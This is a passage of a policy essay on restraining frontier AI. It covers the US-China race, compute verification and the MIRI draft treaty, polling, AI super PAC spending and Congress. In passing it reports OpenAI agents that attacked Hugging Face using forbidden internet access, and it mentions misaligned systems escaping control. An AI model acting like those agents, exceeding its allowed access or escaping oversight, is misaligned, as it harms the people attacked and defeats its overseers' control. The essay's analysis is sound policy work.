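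He is probably right that six months of alignment research in 2023 would have achieved little. But governments could also have used the time to create inspectors and legal powers. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies were still asking for the tools to slow down. However, as Bostrom warns, a pause that seemed pointless might have made people less willing to accept another one later.

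Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly over how much time alignment needs. Amodei would welcome even an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so encouraging rivals to copy them while racing towards it seems to him a bad trade-off.

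Amodei also has a commercial interest in which restraints are considered feasible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a race for profit makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A slower pace would let it keep developing new models, while a ban on superintelligence would stop it from pursuing the most ambitious part of its business. That interest is a reason not to leave the judgment to him, though it does not make his argument wrong.

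Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the two governments to negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume their research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

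## Holding other countries to the same limits

The most common objection to slowing American AI companies is that China would take the lead. It combines four claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones.
2. They would keep racing if American companies slowed down.
3. A lead of a few months would give a country lasting power.
4. The first country to build superintelligence would control it.

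The objection is also much stronger against some restraints than others. An audit takes a company little time, and better security for model weights protects the American lead from theft. But a long pause that bound only American companies would give Chinese companies all that time to catch up.

### How close China is

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. Anthropic, which supports strict controls on chip exports and would benefit commercially from them, says that Chinese developers are "not far behind" on model intelligence. It thinks they have the talent to keep up but lack computing power.

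China is further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia was the second-tier H200, and they were ordering few. That month the Commerce Department also restricted their use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and the low H200 orders could also reflect a Chinese decision to rely on domestic chips, even if they are inferior.

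A lead of seven months is larger than it sounds when models improve quickly. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that a model can complete grows over seven months by a factor of

2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8

If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, the American lead would disappear in about 14 months. That assumes the Chinese companies can keep up their speed without American help. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. A company that learns partly from its rival's models will slow down somewhat when the rival does.

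Short delays would use up only part of the lead. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

### Whether Chinese developers would race on

Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the White House in September while President Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On the public record, Trump has been more reluctant than Xi. But Xi's calls for safety are general and do not bind him, and he has not offered to limit Chinese training runs.

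Chinese experts have been more specific. A mostly Chinese group, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Zeng Yi, one of the group's leaders, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. It also calls for countries to coordinate on verifying safety commitments.

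But the report does not propose a slowdown. It treats crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing problems, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. It leaves out military AI and does not represent any country's position. Some Chinese companies also share their American rivals' ambition to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as a goal in 2025.

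This evidence makes it hard to defend the confident claim that China would refuse a binding limit. It cannot settle the question, because nobody has publicly offered China one.

### What a lead is worth

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. AI could be different if a country's systems built their own successors, because a small lead might then keep growing. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this does not show that nobody could catch up.

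A short lead is more clearly useful for defence. Bessent argued that American companies need to stay ahead to protect against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, so those organisations had some weeks to repair their software before models of that class went on general sale. That is a good reason to keep some lead, but not necessarily to extend it as quickly as possible.

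The claim about control matters most. OpenAI could not control the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If rushing makes control less likely, a country that rushes can reduce its chance of getting what it wants, even if it becomes more likely to finish first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the United States' chance of being first to build superintelligence from 70% to 90%, but lowers the builder's chance of controlling it from 90% to 60%, whether the builder is American or Chinese.

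| Outcome | Slower development | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is first and in control | 63% | 54% |
| China is first and in control | 27% | 6% |
| Nobody is in control | 10% | 40% |

In this example, racing makes a Chinese victory much less likely, but it also makes an American victory less likely. Even someone who thinks permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be nearly as bad as extinction should prefer the slower course. If loss of control were less likely, racing could be the better choice. The China objection therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and evidence about China has no bearing on that.

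### How inspectors could check a limit

Neither government would keep to a burdensome agreement for long if it could not tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors could use four kinds of evidence to check for violations.

A register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. Very few factories can make such chips, so registering new chips is practical, at least outside China. It is harder to register chips already sold or smuggled, and China would have to open its factories to inspectors.

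Inspectors could count the chips at a data centre and compare them with the register. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. One method is to keep secure records of a training run and rerun random pieces of it to check that the results match the records. This would expose company secrets unless the inspectors used sealed equipment that reported only whether the operator had complied.

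Satellites can detect construction, cooling equipment and waste heat, and electricity records can reveal unexplained demand. These methods can find a large building but cannot show what its computers are calculating.

Finally, a large training run needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report a secret project. An agreement could protect and reward those who do, although a Chinese engineer who exposed a military project would be taking an enormous risk.

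The methods are stronger together. If each of the four had an independent 40% chance of exposing a project, the project would escape them all only 13% of the time. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a government hiding a project would try to defeat all four methods at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that better verification also allows more harmless work to continue during a halt, because inspectors can tell it apart from dangerous work.

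### How large a hidden project would be

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages in training. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips the same time. The table is based on an assumed power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

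| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, so a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice it. A violator willing to take longer could use 10,000 chips. That site would look like an ordinary data centre or factory, but inspectors would have more than nine months to find it. A thousand chips would fit in part of a commercial building, and satellites would be almost useless for finding them.

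Chip smuggling is already large enough to matter. The middle estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That many chips of the kind in the example could together complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers, but anyone starting a register today would have to find them.

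Detection gets harder every year because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a model of a given ability. If the compute required keeps halving every eight months, then in about four and a half years 1,000 chips will be able to do in a month what takes 100,000 chips a month now. An agreement whose inspectors can reliably find only large sites would therefore protect the world for a few years, unless it also slowed research into better methods.

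### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty meant to address this problem, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI.

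The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them. The ban would have covered even Apertus, a public Swiss model far behind the frontier, whose training took about six times the limit.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. A group with 16 unmonitored chips would need five years to reach even the treaty's limit (see table). Someone cheating could link 63 such clusters to get about 1,000 chips. That would break the rules, but to catch it, inspectors would have to find dozens of rooms, each using no more power than a small shop.

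The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors in their organisations and demand access to suspicious undeclared sites. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops.

If persuasion failed, members could impose sanctions on a country that violated the treaty, then sabotage its AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. They could take the same steps against countries that never joined. Supporters accept such severe measures because they believe a single successful project could kill everyone. But a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government might use the treaty as a pretext for attacking a rival. Members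 would need a high standard of evidence, and the accused country would need a quick way to disprove the charge.

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. But each side would have to guess what the other would attack, and a misaligned system might escape before any rival attacked.

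Scher and colleagues believe their limits would have been technically sufficient in 2025. They concede that advances in AI could weaken the limits and that governments lack the political will to adopt them.

### Starting with something smaller

According to ABC News's summary, Amodei's September plan has several levels of international agreement. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses", such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop their own successors would be harder still.

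The order in which governments might sign these agreements is not the order in which they could check them.

| Agreement | What inspectors would check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses | Whether anyone is using AI for a forbidden purpose | Run a secret weapons programme |
| Tests before release | Test results, and the model once it is public | Keep the most dangerous model for internal use |
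| Speed limit on self-improvement | How companies use AI in their own research | Call the AI's work human research, or hide the best model |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Chips, training runs and research | Use small hidden clusters or better methods |

An agreement that is easy to reach may achieve little. Dozens of countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would still help against terrorists if governments made their own companies screen customers and block dangerous requests.

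A speed limit would require countries to give up much less than the treaty would. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But the speed of research is harder to measure than the chips the treaty limits. Embedded evaluators could check a speed limit at an American company, but China and the United States seem very unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their best laboratories. Lifland's cap on research computing would be a more practical form of speed limit, since inspectors could combine it with a chip register.

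### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with enough to deter an attack. Such treaties show that enemies can make a deal without trusting each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to monitor the other. Under the New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

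Chips can play some of the role that enriched uranium plays in nuclear controls. Both are scarce, physical and very hard to make, so inspectors can concentrate on a few factories and large sites.

Nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s while the government worked secretly on a bomb, and they discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors would need similar rights under an AI agreement from the start, because a chip register would list only the chips that had been declared.

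The comparison with missiles also fails because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody could count the copies afterwards, so an agreement would have to stop dangerous models from being trained or protect the weights extremely well.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed little, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Negotiators could fix a warhead limit for ten years, but a compute limit might need changing every few months. Cheating could also bring a larger reward. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have overcome the other side's deterrent, but a hidden AI project could give a country a decisive advantage if its systems rapidly improved themselves. The more likely such rapid improvement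 is to be decisive, the more intrusive inspections have to be.

Treaties can also expire. New START did so in February 2026, and Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September, American and Chinese officials included a dialogue on AI in their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The written terms came out after Xi's state visit later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts, which set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

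Neither the White House text nor the Chinese text limits what anyone may build, and the two use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout the quoted passage.

Much of what officials have described since then exists only in their remarks.

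| Subject | Written terms | Reported remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | None beyond the general dialogue | Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release |
| Serious incidents | A communication channel | Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings |
| Military AI | None | Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved |
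| Limits on development | None | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details |

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent's television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

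The incident channel could be useful sooner, since an agent that escapes from an American company might attack a Chinese one, and Beijing might mistake it for an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents promptly to their own governments, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could settle which incidents require a warning.

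Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does little to answer the objection about China.

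Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The request is not binding. A year is very fast for a treaty, but at METR's rate AI models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by then.

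## Turning public concern into law

An audit requirement, a licensing requirement or a ban needs a legislature to pass it, and an American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Most Americans say they want AI restrained in some way. But legislators also want to know whether people will choose candidates based on the issue, and the evidence that they will is much weaker.

### What people tell pollsters

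In a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The summer's events therefore seem to have changed few minds about speed, although the comparison is rough because Pew also recorded "not sure" answers (16%).

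Support varies with the remedy the pollster names. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters about regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked adults about both regulation and a pause.

| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
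| It is extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation | Balara, May 2026 | 77% |
| Development of advanced AI should be slow and heavily regulated | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nearly three-quarters |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 64% |
| Development should pause immediately until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Just under two-thirds |

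The institute's two figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of its respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Many people probably heard both questions as asking whether companies should be careful. "Until safety is proven" is also an easy condition to accept if nobody mentions the downsides of waiting. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Politicians can cite these polls much more safely to support audits or a slower pace than to support a permanent ban.

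The polls are clearer about who should not be in charge. The institute's respondents ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Politicians did little better in the AP-NORC poll, where 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

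People can call AI regulation urgent and still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer mentioned technology. AI has since become much more prominent, but Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it did not decide votes in the November 2026 midterms, except in certain local contests.

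Keeping AI under human control ranks near the top of the public's priorities for AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, so the most common objection to restraint in Washington is based on one of the public's lower priorities.

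### Companies on both sides of the election

Two networks of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) did most of the AI industry's campaigning. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections, though such a gift can free other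 money for campaigning.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. They spent far more on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, than on any other candidate. Sledge's analysis of federal filings found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against him. The table shows his contest and five others, with figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

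| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
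| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Every Republican in the table lost, including the one whom Anthropic's allies had supported, so the results don't show that voters punished the industry. Democrats won both chambers in a landslide. PaidForPolitics calculates in *Did the money win?* (2026) that only 3% of the general-election money from the main Republican super PAC for Senate races backed winners. AI had little to do with those losses. The AI groups' advertisements also mostly avoided AI, as Curi notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), so voters who rejected a candidate were seldom responding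 to an argument about regulation.

The Bores race is no better as a test. His supporters outspent his opponents, and he still lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future removed an author of a law it disliked but didn't get a friendlier replacement. The attack might still frighten other legislators, which was probably its purpose. Bores told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

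The industry seems to have concluded that its support could embarrass a candidate. By late October, the AI groups had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company publicly supported slower development while its president funded the main campaign against strict regulation. This is a reason to judge companies by their political spending as well as their statements.

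The official filings leave gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Lobbying gets less attention than elections but continues every year. For 2024, Meta disclosed about $24 million in federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Meta's total covers every issue it lobbies on, not just AI.

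### What the data-centre votes show

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

Those voters were mostly worried about their own towns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution. In Texas, candidates attacked a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El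 Paso who said rural voters had noticed that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

The results do not show how many people voted for these measures because they fear superintelligence, since voters who had never heard of it had plenty of reasons to support them too. The towns were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already angry. Nationally, 49% of Americans oppose a new data centre in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

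The votes are strong evidence that people will act against a cost they can see on a bill, but they give almost no indication that fear of catastrophe moves people to act. The votes could still slow AI. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But once residents win cheaper electricity or a quieter site, they have no further reason to care how a company tests its models.

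### Allies who want different things

The coalition for restraint is unusually broad. It includes safety researchers, Public Citizen and other consumer groups, child-safety campaigners, trade unions and religious leaders. Pope Leo XIV has warned about AI repeatedly, and in 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged President Trump to develop AI cautiously. The politicians who support restraint range from Bernie Sanders to the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

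This coalition is best at blocking proposals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. State officials, parents' groups and safety advocates had all opposed the moratorium, and they did not need to agree on what states should do about AI.

People who want AI restrained find it hard to agree on a new law. A union may oppose an AI system that replaces truck drivers even if it works as intended, while a safety researcher might welcome the same system. Child-safety groups want rules for chatbots already on sale, but those rules would not cover unreleased models. Some conservatives want restraint but distrust the federal agency that would have to impose it.

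Federal pre-emption of state laws could split the coalition. The industry wants a single set of national rules, and safety groups want compulsory audits and a power to stop dangerous models, so the obvious bargain is to give each side what it wants. If the bill also overrode state laws on chatbots and children, parents' groups would lose those laws in return for a concession that mainly benefited others. A narrower bill could override only state laws on frontier developers, but the companies would gain less from it.

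### Protest and threats

PauseAI keeps its demonstrations legal. Stop AI, a smaller group in California, uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. The defendants hoped to argue at trial that breaking a minor law was necessary to prevent a far greater harm. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to serve Altman with a subpoena in the case. The protests won press coverage, but no company stopped work because of them.

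That same month, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Such threats are wrong whatever the person fears from AI, and they damage the cause. They frighten employees, who are among the best sources of warnings about a company, and give executives a reason to close their buildings and treat critics as a security problem.

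The best evidence on how voters react to protest comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic vote among nearby white voters, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. The finding may not carry over fully to AI, because those protesters sought rights for people whom the state was openly mistreating, while the danger from AI is mostly in the future, but nothing suggests that violence would work better for AI.

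### What the administration will accept

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

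He has therefore moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some oversight, but has not endorsed a binding law. Public opinion gave him a reason to move, as 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. The summer's break-ins and the companies' own calls for help may also have mattered, but it is not clear from his statements which of these persuaded him.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

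Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. That would be enough to pass almost anything in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, though, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. If Trump vetoed a frontier AI bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

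Congress can investigate without passing a law. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will gain committee chairs and the power to issue subpoenas. They could demand the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, or ask OpenAI's staff under oath what they told the company's leaders in May about the agents' forbidden internet access. The administration could resist in court, but a company would find it harder to refuse. These hearings could improve a later bill by showing which checks failed.

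Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. Representative Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) argues that the party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to act. Some new members want much more than disclosure. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, supports a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Hashim expects a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) considers a federal standard possible but does not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

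### The danger of legislating after a scare

Opponents of quick legislation argue that a frightened Congress passes whatever proposals are already available. The law professor Roberta Romano argued this in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed within months of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. She found that several of its main provisions were old proposals with little evidence behind them. A bad law is also hard to remove, because companies that have already paid to comply with it have little reason to oppose it if it keeps out new competitors.

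Legislators are more likely to make a mistake when they regulate AI, because a definition or compute threshold can be out of date within a year. Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024, but its legislators had to postpone it before it took effect because businesses and the governor doubted it was workable. Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans in Colorado's 8th District, was one of the law's sponsors.

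Many good safety laws followed a disaster. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drugmakers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Reformers had been promoting a stronger drug law since 1933 but could not get it passed until people died. Waiting for public alarm to subside before legislating can mean that no law passes. The journalist Casey Newton, as summarised by Newsroom America, points out that Congress never passed meaningful regulation of social media despite years of debate after 2016.

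The objection is stronger against some laws than others. Incident reporting and access for inspectors produce evidence needed for later rules, and Congress could repeal them without much loss if they proved useless. A mistaken training licence or ban would do far more harm, and with an expiry date, its supporters would have to defend it again once the scare had passed.
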